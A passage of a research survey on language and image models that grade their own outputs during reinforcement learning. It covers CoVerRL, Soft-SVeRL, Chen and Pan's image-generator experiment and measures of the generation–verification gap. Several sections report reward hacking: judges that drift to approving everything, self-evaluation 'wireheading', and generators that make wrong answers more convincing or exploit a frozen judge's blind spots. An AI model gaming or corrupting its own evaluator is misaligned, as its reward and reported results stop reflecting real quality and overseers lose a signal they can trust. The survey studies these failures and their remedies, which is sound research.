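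The frozen verifier's error rate rose past 35%, while the co-trained verifier's fell. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 9.8% of AIME 2025 problems at the first attempt when trained with the frozen verifier, and 18.2% when trained with the co-trained one. With 16 attempts per problem, the figures were 28.8% and 47.0%. As in RL Tango's experiment, the frozen verifier was weak.

Much of CoVerRL's overall gain depends on a bonus it gives to correct-looking solutions of unusual length when agreement is high, which keeps the attempts varied. Averaged over five benchmarks, the version with neither verifier nor bonus scored 35.8%. Adding the verifier raised this to 37.0%, and adding the bonus as well raised it to 42.3%. Li and colleagues didn't report the bonus without a verifier. They acknowledge that a weak starting model would agree with itself on too few questions to train the verifier well.

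### Sci-CoE: a few labels, then none

*Sci-CoE* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) starts with labels and then removes them. Its model answers science questions and writes checking strategies, such as confirming a physical property or calculating backwards from the result. A fixed outside model with 235 billion parameters applies each strategy to each solution, producing a table of passes and failures much like CURE's table of programs and tests.

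The first stage uses reference answers to 4,000 questions to identify correct solutions. A strategy that passes all the correct solutions receives a reward equal to the share of wrong ones it rejects. The second stage uses 18,000 to 30,000 questions without answers. Each solution's reward is the share of strategies it passes, and solutions that pass at least 80% are treated as correct when scoring strategies.

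With this reward alone, the model began to write near-identical strategies, such as simple format checks, which can make agreement too easy again. He and colleagues therefore convert each strategy into a vector that represents its meaning. They reward strategies whose vectors stay near the centre of the group, which discourages irrelevant strategies, and lie in different directions from that centre.

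Qwen3-8B's score on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, rose from 61.6% to 65.7%. When He and colleagues skipped the labelled stage and used only the agreement reward, the score fell to 58.1%, compared with 63.1% when the labelled stage came first. The gap between those two results is about ten of the test's 198 questions, and the gaps on two larger tests were below half a point. The unlabelled stage still relies on a larger model to apply Qwen3-8B's strategies. When Qwen3-8B applied them itself, its score fell to 59.6%.

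### Why collapse needs many problems

A model trained by voting can end up giving the same answer to every question, but this happens only with large training sets. Wrong votes on single questions don't explain either fact. Shafayat and colleagues saw no such collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, and suggested that the model settles on an answer to each problem before it finds a shortcut that works for all of them. Ding (2026) develops this idea into a theory in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, citing experiments by Bingxiang He and colleagues in which training was stable with up to 128 problems but the model exploited the reward with 512 or more.

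In Ding's model, every problem has two possible answers, + and −. The preference for + on problem $i$ is

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

where $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone, $v$ is common to all problems, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the common part. In a language model, $v$ could be a habit such as favouring a certain number. With three attempts per problem and a majority vote, the average push towards + is

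$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

where $p$ is the probability of answering +. The push always favours the answer that the model already prefers. It is strongest at a probability of about 79%.

A bias shared across problems grows while the model's preferences are weak and shrinks once they are strong. For example, if the model has a 60% preference for + on one problem and a 60% preference for − on another, their pushes on $v$ are equal and opposite. If chance then moves $v$ slightly towards +, so that the preferences become 65% for + and 55% for −, the pushes become 0.068 and 0.025, and $v$ moves further towards +. If both preferences had started at 90%, the same kind of shift would make them 92% and 88%, with pushes of 0.062 and 0.080, and $v$ would move back.

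With $N$ problems, each $u_i$ gets only $1/N$ of the training, but $v$ gets a contribution from every problem. A larger training set delays the point at which the problems become confident and gives the common bias longer to grow. Collapse begins at roughly

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln(F^*/F_0)}$$

problems, where $\delta$ is the size of the initial random bias, $F_0$ is the push at the start and $F^*$ is the maximum push, 0.096. In simulations with $\lambda$ = 0.1 and initial preferences of 62%, the threshold was about 536 problems. Halving $\lambda$ roughly quadruples it.

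Ding also trained a small Transformer to decide whether the first three of six digits add up to more than the last three. One version subtracted the network's output for the same digits with the halves swapped, which cancels any bias common to all questions. This version never collapsed, but adding a common bias back made it collapse. The theory's predictions from the untrained network matched the outcome in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. Rewarding a balance between the two answers stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network learned another rule unrelated to the task.

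Two of Shafayat and colleagues' remedies fit this account. Training on the one-third of problems with the strongest majorities avoided collapse through three passes over the data, as expected if a common bias affects those problems less. Training also stayed stable when the labels came from a single vote by the starting model, since fixed labels don't change as the model drifts.

The theory doesn't include a verifier, and Ding didn't test the theory on a pretrained language model. A verifier could break the cycle by rejecting solutions that end in the same stock answer, but CoVerRL's verifier shares the generator's weights, so the same bias could affect its judgment. CoVerRL's runs were also short, with two passes over the MATH training set. Shafayat and colleagues' vote-trained model collapsed on MATH problems only after more than two passes.

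## Soft-SVeRL: when a model learns to approve everything it writes

CoVerRL takes its labels from a vote, but a model can also reward itself by grading its answers one at a time. Yuan, Pang and colleagues tried this in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). They first trained Llama 2 70B on about 5,000 examples based on human answers and rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each request and scored each out of five. They used direct preference optimization (DPO) to make the highest-scoring answer more likely relative to the lowest-scoring one. Over two rounds, the share of its answers that GPT-4 preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 9.94% to 15.38% and then 20.44%. Its agreement with human rankings also rose, from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%, although it got no new grading examples. But its answers more than doubled in length, which may have inflated the win rate. Yuan and colleagues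 also expected the gains to level off.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added a meta-judge, in which the same model compares two of its own gradings of one answer. Over four rounds, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% without the meta-judge. But after one round, the meta-judge preferred the more generous grading 98% of the time, up from 63%. The judge also became more lenient. After two rounds, its average score for the starting model's answers had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7. Later work found that self-judging models stop improving. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), the win rate of one such model fell from 21.8% to 16.9% in the third round. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the quality difference between a model's best and worst answers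 shrank ninefold over four rounds, which left the model little to learn from. Using the starting model's worst answers for contrast raised the best win rate from 19.7% to 29.1%. Replacing the self-judge with a 13-billion-parameter outside judge also helped.

### A reward built from a checklist

In May 2026, Saurabh Dash and colleagues at the AI company Cohere published *Soft-SVeRL*, which studies self-grading on a task where the model has to follow instructions about things like length, format and forbidden words. A rule-based program can check perfectly whether the model followed them, but the self-grading model never trains on those checks. Dash and colleagues use the program to evaluate the results and to train a separate model for comparison.

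Before training, DeepSeek-R1 turns each request into a checklist, usually of five to eight yes-or-no questions. The verifier answers each question separately, and in the simplest version the reward is the share of items it approves. Suppose a request asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel". An answer that meets only the first two requirements earns 2/3, whereas an all-or-nothing reward would be 0.

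Averaging separate verdicts also reduces noise. If their errors are independent, the variance of the average over $K$ items is at most $1/(4K)$, or 0.083 for three items, compared with up to 0.25 for a single verdict on the whole answer. The benefit depends on the verifier. With the open model GPT-OSS-20B as an outside judge, training reached 84.20% with checklists and 80.80% with single verdicts on IFEval, a test of 541 such requests. With the larger GPT-OSS-120B, single verdicts did slightly better, at 85.58% against 85.00%.

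### Two ways to earn more reward

A generator graded by a separate, fixed model can raise its reward only by changing its answers, but if the same weights do both jobs, the reward also rises when the judge becomes more lenient. Suppose 20% of the model's answers to the Paris request meet all three requirements, and the rest fail only by using the forbidden word "travel". An accurate judge gives an average reward of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.73. If the model improves until half of its answers meet every requirement, the average rises to 0.83. If the judge instead starts to overlook the forbidden word half the time, the average rises to 0.87, even though only 20% of the answers are right.

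In general, the gradient of the average reward has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)R_\theta(y) = \sum_y R_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) + \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta R_\theta(y)$$

Here $\theta$ is the shared set of weights, $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability of writing answer $y$, and $R_\theta(y)$ is the reward the model gives it. The first part makes high-scoring answers more common. The second part raises the scores of answers the model already writes, and is zero if the verifier has its own weights. Ordinary GRPO treats each reward as a fixed number and computes only the first part, so the verifier would change only as a side effect. But Dash and colleagues describe an unprotected run that optimised both roles jointly on the verifier's own reward.

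In that run, the model's IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps while its measured reward improved. Dash and colleagues call this failure *always-yes collapse*, because the judge ends up approving nearly every item in every answer. All the answers to a request then earn the same reward, which leaves GRPO with no training signal. The missing signal explains why the model would stop improving, but not why it got worse. The damage presumably happens earlier, when the judge is lenient but still scores some bad answers above good ones.

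### Shared biases and coupled gradients

Dash and colleagues identify two causes. The first is shared biases. The answers the generator produces most easily may also be the ones its judge is most overconfident about. The second is that the two roles are coupled, so an update can raise the reward by changing the judge.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), Africa and Ting give a rough idea of the size of each effect. They had models with 7 to 8 billion parameters perform a task and grade their own work, and either ignored the grade in training or used it as the reward. On summaries, the grades exceeded the true scores by about 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1 when training ignored them, and by about 0.92 when they were the reward, so coupling added about 0.37. The 0.55 probably overstates the original bias, because the true score measured word overlap with a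 reference summary, and a good summary can score low on that. On arithmetic and on classifying film reviews, where the right answer is clear, the models hardly overrated themselves unless the grade was the reward.

Coupling can harm the generator even when the judge is accurate. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) trains one small set of added weights both to write programs and to compare them. The model outputs each comparison as a single token, so training on comparisons can make it less likely to write full programs. The paper therefore treats a sharp drop in program length as a warning sign.

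Reward can rise because the answers become more convincing, even if the judge hasn't changed. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts about grade-school mathematics, using an answer format that suppressed its reasoning and kept its accuracy near 20%. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 65% to 91%, while accuracy stayed the same. On a smaller sample, the share accepted by a frozen copy of the original judge also rose, from 65% to 89%, so the wrong answers must have become more convincing. This inflation disappeared when Zhou rewarded exact matches with the answer key instead. An experiment on image generators in the next section distinguishes more directly between a judge that has changed and one that is being exploited.

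Zhou also made the same judge much stricter by having it write down its own answer before using the proposed one, which reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted to 1.2%. When it was told to recompute the answer but not to write it down first, it still accepted 71.9%. The judge could solve 93% of these problems itself, so it had a large advantage over the generator. The method also requires answers that a program can match exactly, which many requests don't have.

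### Four remedies

To keep the shared model from collapsing, *Soft-SVeRL* first has the judge vote several times on each item. An item passes only if at least 75% of the votes are "yes". Suppose the answer that uses "travel" gets eight "yes" votes out of eight for the three bullet points, seven for mentioning Paris and four for avoiding the forbidden word. The first two items pass and the last fails.

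The model also trains on judging gold examples, which are items with known labels. These teach it what counts as meeting a requirement, independently of its own answers.

Replayed examples come from the model's current answers, so they are on-policy. An example gets the label "yes" if at least 75% of the judge's own votes were "yes", and "no" if at most 37.5% were. Training leaves out anything in between. In the example, the items about bullet points and Paris become "yes" examples, and the one about "travel" is left out. But if the judge had overlooked the forbidden word in six of its eight votes, that item would have become a "yes" example too. Replay can therefore reinforce a mistake that the judge makes consistently.

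The last remedy penalizes approvals in failed answers. If an answer fails any item, training makes "yes" verdicts less likely on every item of that answer that received at least one "yes". In the example, this discourages the four mistaken votes about "travel", but also the 15 correct votes about the bullet points and Paris. Too strong a penalty would make the judge reject good work.

The full objective is

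$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{answers}} + \lambda_v R_{\text{labels}} - \lambda_p R_{\text{yes}}$$

where $R_{\text{answers}}$ is the checklist reward, $R_{\text{labels}}$ rewards verdicts that match the gold and replayed labels, and $R_{\text{yes}}$ is the rate of approvals in failed answers. The weights $\lambda_v$ and $\lambda_p$ set the strength of the last two terms.

The penalty works only while the judge still rejects something. Once the judge approves every item, every answer counts as a complete success, so there are no failed answers to penalise. The replayed labels would also all be "yes", and only the gold examples could correct the judge.

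### How well the remedies worked

Dash and colleagues trained four versions for 100 steps each, starting from a model that scored 73.89% on IFEval.

| Version | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|
| Gold examples, 3 votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.77 |
| Gold examples, 3 votes, penalty weight 0.1 | 75.56 |
| Gold and replayed examples, 3 votes | 76.27 |
| Gold and replayed examples, 8 votes | 77.02 |

Each change added less than one point, or about four of the test's 541 requests, so it is uncertain how much any single remedy helped. The total gain of 3.1 points is better evidence that the combination helps. But these runs lasted only 100 steps, compared with 400 for the unprotected run. They show that a self-judging model can improve for a while, but not whether the remedies would prevent a collapse in a longer run.

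The next table shows IFEval scores for models trained with a fixed judge, or with the exact rules.

| Source of the reward | After 200 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model as judge | 73.83 | – |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 82.41 | 84.20 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.00 | 85.00 |
| Exact rules | 87.20 | 88.92 |

The starting model is the most informative of these judges. It has the generator's original biases, but because it is fixed, updates to the generator can't make it more lenient. Training with it left the score almost unchanged, while the unprotected shared model lost 19 points. This suggests that a weak or biased judge makes the reward useless, and that coupling the judge to the generator makes the reward harmful. The comparison is loose because the shared run was twice as long.

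The best self-judging version scored 3.2 points higher than the model trained with the fixed starting judge, in half as many steps. It also had gold examples and eight votes per item instead of one, so sharing weights may not explain the gain. A fairer test would train a separate copy of the judge on the same gold examples. The models trained with the two outside judges did much better, even allowing for their longer runs.

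The self-judging model also relied on checklists written by DeepSeek-R1. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, replacing those checklists with ones written by the starting model lowered the score after 200 steps from 82.41% to 75.07%. A model that both wrote its own checklists and judged its own answers would probably score below 77.02%.

### Cases where self-grading worked

Some self-grading models have done well without a reported collapse. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned nearly as much from its own judgments as from those of much larger models, on four benchmarks that include medical and scientific questions. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), Ye, Yue and colleagues had models grade their own answers on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, with marking criteria written by doctors to guide the grading.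 The models improved at both answering and grading. After training on 4,000 of the easier examples, Qwen3-32B outscored GPT-5 on HealthBench's hard examples.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves that repeated self-rewarding can steadily improve a model under certain conditions. However, the reward in the proof is the probability that the model assigns to an answer, so the result doesn't cover written verdicts like those in *Soft-SVeRL*.

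Early success may not last, either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model rewarded by its own evaluations at first became much better at reasoning. When training continued long after accuracy levelled off, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the true answers to 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

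## A controlled experiment on image generators that score themselves

When a model's scores for its own work rise while the work gets worse, either the generator is producing outputs that the judge overrates or the judge itself has changed. Chen and Pan (2026) call the first failure *exploiting* and the second *rewriting*. Their paper, *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, separates the two in an experiment on models that both make and understand images.

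The main model, Scale-RAE, joins a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to an image generator with 2.4 billion. The generator starts from random noise and removes it in 50 steps to produce a *latent*, a set of numbers that a decoder can turn into a picture. *Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) explains that understanding and generation share one representation in this design, so the language model can read a latent without decoding it. The language model judges whether the latent matches the prompt, and its raw score for the answer "Yes" is the reward.

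### Four versions of one training run

Chen and Pan compared two scores. The *semantic* score is the "Yes" score just described. The *denoising* score adds fresh noise to a finished latent and measures how accurately the model predicts the way to remove it. It reflects the model's confidence in the image and doesn't directly measure how well the image matches the prompt, so it serves as a control.

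The experiment computed each score in two ways, using either a frozen judge that keeps the original weights throughout or a shared judge that uses the weights being trained. The generator trains the same number of weights in all four versions, so within each kind of score the only difference is which weights compute it.

Each run lasts 2,000 GRPO updates, and each update uses 12 images for one prompt. Every version has five runs with different random seeds, and runs with the same seed use the same prompts in the same order. A shared judge changes only as a side effect of training the generator, unlike the judge in the unprotected *Soft-SVeRL* run.

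For evidence from outside the generator, Chen and Pan used a panel of three scorers that share no weights with it. The scorers, HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward, were trained to predict which images people prefer, and the panel's score is their average on a common scale. Chen and Pan measured the final result on GenEval, which has 553 short prompts about the number, colour and position of objects, and DPG-Bench, which has 1,065 detailed prompts. Before training, Scale-RAE scored 49.5% on GenEval and 76.9 out of 100 on DPG-Bench.

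| Score | Judge | GenEval change (points) | DPG-Bench change | Variety of images (original = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Frozen | −7.6 | −3.0 | 0.91 |
| Semantic | Shared | −9.4 | −3.9 | 0.85 |
| Denoising | Frozen | −0.3 | – | 0.60 |
| Denoising | Shared | −0.2 | – | 0.56 |

### Exploiting a judge that cannot change

With the frozen semantic judge, the self-score rose and the panel's score fell in all five runs. Because the judge did not change, the generator must have moved towards images that the judge overrates.

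These images look normal. In one example, a cat that should be looking out of a window faces the viewer instead, and in another a white truck becomes a van. Chen and Pan also measured how unlikely the final images were according to the original model. The images from the frozen-judge runs scored 0.345, while 95% of the original model's own images score below 0.414. The frozen-judge images also stayed varied. The denoising runs lost about 40% of their variety while their GenEval scores hardly changed, so a check for repetitive images would have flagged those runs and missed the frozen-judge ones.

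Three people compared pairs of images for 100 prompts without knowing which model had made each image. When "cannot tell" answers are excluded, they thought the original model followed the prompt better in 67.9% of comparisons with the frozen-judge model and 74.1% with the shared-judge model. They had no clear preference about image quality, and in more than 80% of comparisons they saw no distortion in either image. The most common fault was a wrong action or pose. Someone who saw only the images would probably have missed the problem.

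A common safeguard is the KL penalty, which keeps the generator close to its starting point. Chen and Pan tried six penalty strengths with the shared judge, and the median panel score fell at all six. The strongest penalty nearly stopped the fall but also cut the gain in self-score from 3.89 to 0.69. The penalty can't target the judge's blind spots when they lie among images that the original model was already likely to generate.

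### Changing the judge

To find out whether shared weights damage the judge itself, Chen and Pan prepared 300 test cases before training, each with a prompt, a good image that satisfies it and a bad one that doesn't. They measured the judge's AUC ("area under the curve"), which here is the probability that the judge scores the good image above the bad one. AUC is 1 for a perfect judge and 0.5 for one that guesses.

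The original judge's AUC was 0.812, so it ranked about 56 of the 300 pairs wrongly. After training with shared weights, the median AUC across the five runs was 0.630, or about 111 wrong pairs, and the highest was 0.669. The judge became worse at spotting all three kinds of bad image in the test and did worst on near misses, where its AUC was 0.585.

The shared judge lost some of its ability to tell good images from bad ones, even though nothing in the training objective rewarded it for doing so. This damage differs from the always-yes collapse in *Soft-SVeRL*. A judge that added the same amount to every score would keep its AUC and do no harm under GRPO.

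It is less certain how much this damage further harmed the images. The shared-judge model lost only 1.8 more GenEval points than the frozen-judge model, which lost about four fifths as much. The main statistical test compares how far the self-score and the panel's score moved apart. All five shared runs had a larger gap than any of the five frozen runs, which would happen by chance once in 252 times. But the self-score is part of that gap, so a judge that inflated its scores would widen it even if the images were no worse. In a separate set of runs, which gives better evidence, the panel's score fell by 1.19 with a shared judge and 0.58 with a frozen one, and the ranges across seeds didn't overlap.

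Shared judging can also fail much more visibly. In *Prism*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained SenseNova-U1 to produce alternating text and images, using a copy of the model to judge whether the text and images were reliable. In the run that updated this judge along with the generator, the share of outputs that passed both checks rose from 50.6% to 87.4%. Training then broke down, and by the end 70.59% of outputs contained no image. With a frozen judge, every output contained images and the model's GenEval score rose from 85.8% to 89.2%.

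The frozen judge may have stayed reliable in *Prism* because the generator had less opportunity to exploit it. Training lasted only 38 updates, and *Prism* used the judge's verdicts to decide which outputs the model should imitate, correct or avoid, whereas Scale-RAE trained its model to maximise the judge's score. Zhang and colleagues compared only one run of each kind, so the contrast between the two studies is suggestive at best.

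### How a frozen judge becomes stale

A frozen judge always gets the same AUC on the 300 test cases, because neither the judge nor the cases change. But over the 2,000 updates, its agreement with the panel on the generator's current images fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Chen and Pan measured this agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two scorers put the images in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. A fixed test therefore can't show that a judge has become nearly useless for the images it has to score.

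Part of the fall may come from selection. If training leaves mostly images that the judge scores highly, the remaining differences between scores are small, and errors account for a larger share of them. The problem is just as serious for GRPO, because it learns from those differences.

Chen and Pan trained the generator for five rounds of 2,000 updates, keeping the judge frozen during each round and retraining it between rounds on current images that it had labelled itself. The correlation recovered after each retraining but declined again within every round, and its median peak fell from 0.50 after the first retraining to 0.19 after the fourth. Retraining can adapt the judge to new images, but if the judge wrongly approves an image, it then trains on that mistake. The experiment had only three seeds and no comparison run with labels from the panel, so it doesn't show how much better outside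 labels would have worked.

A fixed judge can become less accurate as image generators change, even if nobody trains against it. GenEval scores images with an object detector and an image-matching model that have stayed the same since its release. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared GenEval's scores with human judgments of eight image generators. The two differed by at most about three points for the two oldest models, but GenEval gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 75.4% where people gave it 93.1%. The detector had learned from photographs in which dining tables usually have chairs or people around them, and it failed to find a table that a newer model had drawn without either. Such errors matter less when comparing one model before and after training, as Chen and Pan do, but training could also change the kind of image that the detector misreads.

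### A locked judge and a few outside scores

The first of the three parts of Chen and Pan's repair is to freeze the judge after a warm-up. The judge shares the generator's current weights for the first 250 updates, and a copy saved at that point serves as the judge for the rest of training. The warm-up lets the judge adapt to the generator's early changes, but its benefit is uncertain. With no other protection, the GenEval score fell 4.6 points when the judge was frozen after the warm-up and 7.6 points when it was frozen from the start. In the separate set of runs, however, the panel's score fell about as far with either judge (0.54 and 0.58). The warm-up also reduced the judge's AUC by 0.056.

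The second part has the locked judge score each latent four times, once as it is and three times with increasing amounts of noise added, and sums the scores. To score well, an image then has to match the prompt even when noise obscures it, which makes it harder for the generator to exploit a quirk of the finished latent. The extra scores take little compute because they require no decoding.

The third part sends about one image in 16 to the panel. To choose which ones, the method keeps a second judge that continues to share the generator's weights. This live judge no longer sets any rewards. For each image, the method calculates

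$$h = R_{\text{live}} - R_{\text{locked}}$$

where the two terms are the live and locked judges' scores for the latent without added noise. A large positive $h$ marks an image that the live judge has come to rate more highly than the locked one. When the running average of $h^2$ is high compared with recent updates, the three images with the largest $h$ out of the group of 12 go to the panel. The threshold adjusts so that this happens in about a quarter of updates, and 1/4 × 3/12 = 1/16.

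The panel's score, converted to the same scale, replaces the self-score for those three images. In these updates, the other nine receive a corrected self-score:

$$y = s + b_0 + b_1 h$$

Here $s$ is the locked judge's score relative to the rest of the group. The method estimates $b_0$ and $b_1$ from images that the panel has scored, giving recent ones more weight. In practice $b_1$ was negative. If $b_0$ were 0 and $b_1$ were −0.5, an image with a self-score of 1.2 and an $h$ of 0.8 would receive a reward of 0.8. A few outside scores can therefore change the rewards of images the panel never scores.

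The table gives final scores for Scale-RAE and for Show-o2, a second model with a different design. The Qwen judge in the last row is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an outside model that assesses how well the decoded image matches the prompt.

| Source of the reward | Images scored from outside | Scale-RAE: GenEval | Scale-RAE: DPG-Bench | Show-o2: GenEval | Show-o2: DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 49.5 | 76.9 | 73.0 | 85.0 |
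| Locked judge only | None | 44.9 | 74.5 | 69.4 | 82.1 |
| Locked judge and panel, fixed schedule | 1 in 16 | 54.4 | 78.3 | 75.5 | 85.5 |
| The same, with noisy views | 1 in 16 | 58.5 | 80.5 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
| Full method | 1 in 16 | 60.2 | 81.3 | 79.2 | 86.5 |
| Panel only | All | 51.5 | 77.8 | 74.3 | 85.2 |
| Qwen judge only | All | 56.0 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 85.9 |

The outside scores account for most of the improvement. Adding them to the locked judge raised Scale-RAE's GenEval score by 9.5 points. The noisy views added another 4.1 points, and choosing and using the outside scores according to drift added 1.7. This last gain grew to 3.4 points when the panel scored only one image in 64. The full method took 2.9 seconds per update, compared with 7.4 for scoring every image with the panel and 10.4 for the Qwen judge.

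Using the panel for every image worked worse than using it for a few. The panel's score rose by 1.39, compared with 0.34 under the full method, but both benchmark scores were lower. The generator apparently began to exploit the panel too. Mixing two imperfect judges may make each harder to exploit, but the panel-only runs also lacked the noisy views, which could also explain the difference.

The full method outscored the Qwen judge, but without noisy views, the locked judge with occasional panel scores scored 1.6 GenEval points below the Qwen judge on Scale-RAE and 1.3 below on Show-o2. The results don't include a run with noisy views but no outside scores, so they can't establish whether noisy views alone would have limited the exploitation.

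Show-o2 is a useful second test because it started out much stronger than Scale-RAE and still lost 3.6 GenEval points with the locked judge alone. Its results confirm that self-scoring can fail and that the repair helps. But Chen and Pan compared frozen and shared judges only on Scale-RAE, so the evidence separating exploiting the judge from rewriting it comes only from that model.

### What would carry over to text

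Both kinds of failure can occur in models that don't generate images. Any model that scores its own outputs with its current weights could become a worse judge as a side effect of training, and any fixed judge can have blind spots, as Zhou's experiment with grade-school mathematics suggests.

Locking the judge and choosing outputs for outside checks should also work for text, since both need only a score for each finished answer. The noisy views have no direct equivalent in text, because they are made by gradually adding noise to a continuous latent. Chen and Pan suggest scoring unfinished answers instead but didn't test this. The version of their method without noisy views is therefore the closest to what a language model could use today, and it fell slightly short of the Qwen judge.

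The size of the effects may not carry over either. Scale-RAE's judge gives a single raw score with no written reasoning, while many language-model judges analyse an answer before giving a verdict. Reasoning could make a judge harder to exploit, but it also means that updates to shared weights can alter the judge's behaviour in more ways.

### The panel's own blind spots

The three panel scorers are learned models too, and two of them have known biases. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) reports that HPSv2 was trained on a dataset of about 434,000 images, with one person's choice for each pair, and PickScore on choices made by users of a public web application. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) found that PickScore gives higher scores to images with dim lighting, simple compositions and muted colours, while HPSv2 has contrasting biases. Averaging several scorers cancels some of these biases and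 makes the reward harder to exploit.

Averaging can't correct a fault that all the scorers miss. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) collected 202 pairs of images in which one had an obvious defect, such as a duplicated limb or a distorted object. HPSv2 scored the intact image higher in only 53% of pairs, barely better than chance, and ImageReward did so in 68%. A generator could therefore produce more such defects without lowering its average score much.

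The panel's verdict on Scale-RAE is still credible because the human comparisons support it. When at least two of the three raters preferred the same image, the panel agreed with them 75.9% of the time. Agreement was lower, at 67.4%, in comparisons between the full method and the Qwen judge. Independent evidence matters most there because the panel had helped train one of the two models. The raters preferred the full method's images in 61.1% of the comparisons in which they made a choice. Those ratings cover 100 prompts and one training run of each model.

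## Does the verifier's advantage last from round to round?

Whether a verifier seems to keep its advantage depends on which answers it judges, as Chen and Pan's image experiment with a frozen judge showed. It also depends on how researchers calculate the advantage, because an unchanged verifier's advantage can grow by one measure and shrink by another.

### Four ways to measure one verifier

The most direct measure is the generation–verification gap in points. But a generator that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, however good its verifier is. Song and colleagues therefore also use a *relative gap*, which divides the gain on each question by the generator's error rate on that question, then averages the results:

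$$\text{gap}_{\text{rel}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{J_x(\text{filtered}) - J_x}{1 - J_x}\right]$$

Here $J_x$ is the share of correct answers to question $x$. Several papers on co-training report the verifier's accuracy, either on the generator's current answers or on a fixed set, rather than either gap.

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones, and the generator is right 40% of the time on every question. Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 36 of the 40 correct ones and 24 of the 60 wrong ones. An answer picked at random from those accepted is correct 36/60 = 60% of the time, a gap of 20 points over the generator's 40%. The last two columns repeat the calculation after the generator has improved to 80%. In one, the verifier is as skilled as before, while in the other, the generator's errors have become subtler and the verifier rejects only 30%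 of them.

| Percent, except the gap | Start | Later, same skill | Later, subtler errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's accuracy | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Accuracy after filtering | 60 | 90 | 83.7 |
| Gap (points) | 20 | 10 | 3.7 |
| Relative gap | 33 | 50 | 19 |
| Verdict accuracy, current answers | 72 | 84 | 78 |
| Verdict accuracy, starting answers | 72 | 72 | 72 |

In the middle column, the gap halves because there are fewer errors left to remove. Verdict accuracy rises because more of the answers are correct, and this verifier judges correct answers better than wrong ones. In the last column, the verifier catches half the share of errors it caught at the start, yet its verdict accuracy is six points higher. The score on the fixed set does not change. If the verifier had meanwhile learned to reject 80% of the starting generator's errors, that score would have risen to 84% while the verifier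 missed most of the current errors.

The same effect inflates the gains in verdict accuracy that *CoVerRL* reports. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B's verdict accuracy rose by 32.5 points, but its lead over a verifier that approves everything grew only from 3.9 to 9.7 points.

A gap can also widen because the generator gets worse. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight models invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. After each pass through the data, they tested whether a model could state a fact and whether it could recognise it. Recognition came first, so a gap opened, and in most models it closed as both skills approached their limit. They then trained the models on unrelated facts. The models quickly lost the ability to state the invented facts but still recognised many of them, so the gap reopened although neither skill had improved. Forgetting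 could widen the gap in the same way in a model that learns from its own answers, which these models did not do.

### A gap that closes in two or three rounds

Song and colleagues published the first systematic study of the gap in December 2024. They sampled 128 answers to each question and had the same model check each answer once. On grade-school mathematics, with a written yes-or-no check, the results for three models of the Qwen-1.5 family were:

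| Parameters | Solving accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Relative gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.31 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| 7 billion | 53.17 | 4.07 | 14.06 |
| 72 billion | 74.55 | 3.55 | 21.82 |

As models grow from 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap shrinks but the relative gap grows. The verifier can even appear to help by one measure and hurt by the other. When the 7-billion-parameter model scored answers from 1 to 10 and kept only those rated at least 9, the gap was 0.70 points and the relative gap was −0.35%. The relative gap gives heavy weight to losses on questions the model usually gets right. A drop in accuracy from 95% to 90% counts as −100%, while a rise from 10% to 20% counts as only +11%.

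With some checking methods, including scoring from 1 to 10, the relative gap rose steadily with the model's pre-training compute, while the absolute gap showed no clear trend. Among instruction-tuned models, the relative gap rose this way in only one family out of three.

The task mattered as much as model size. On trivia questions the gap stayed below one point for every model, even though Qwen-2 72B answered 41% of them correctly. Song and colleagues had expected this, because checking a fact requires much the same knowledge as recalling it. Davidson and colleagues did find a gap for facts, but they supplied the wrong answers. Song's models had to reject their own wrong guesses, which they presumably tended to judge correct.

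On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest models improved, even though checking a finished grid just requires applying the rules. Filtering raised Qwen-2 72B's score from 8.8% to 25.8% but did not help the 7-billion-parameter version.

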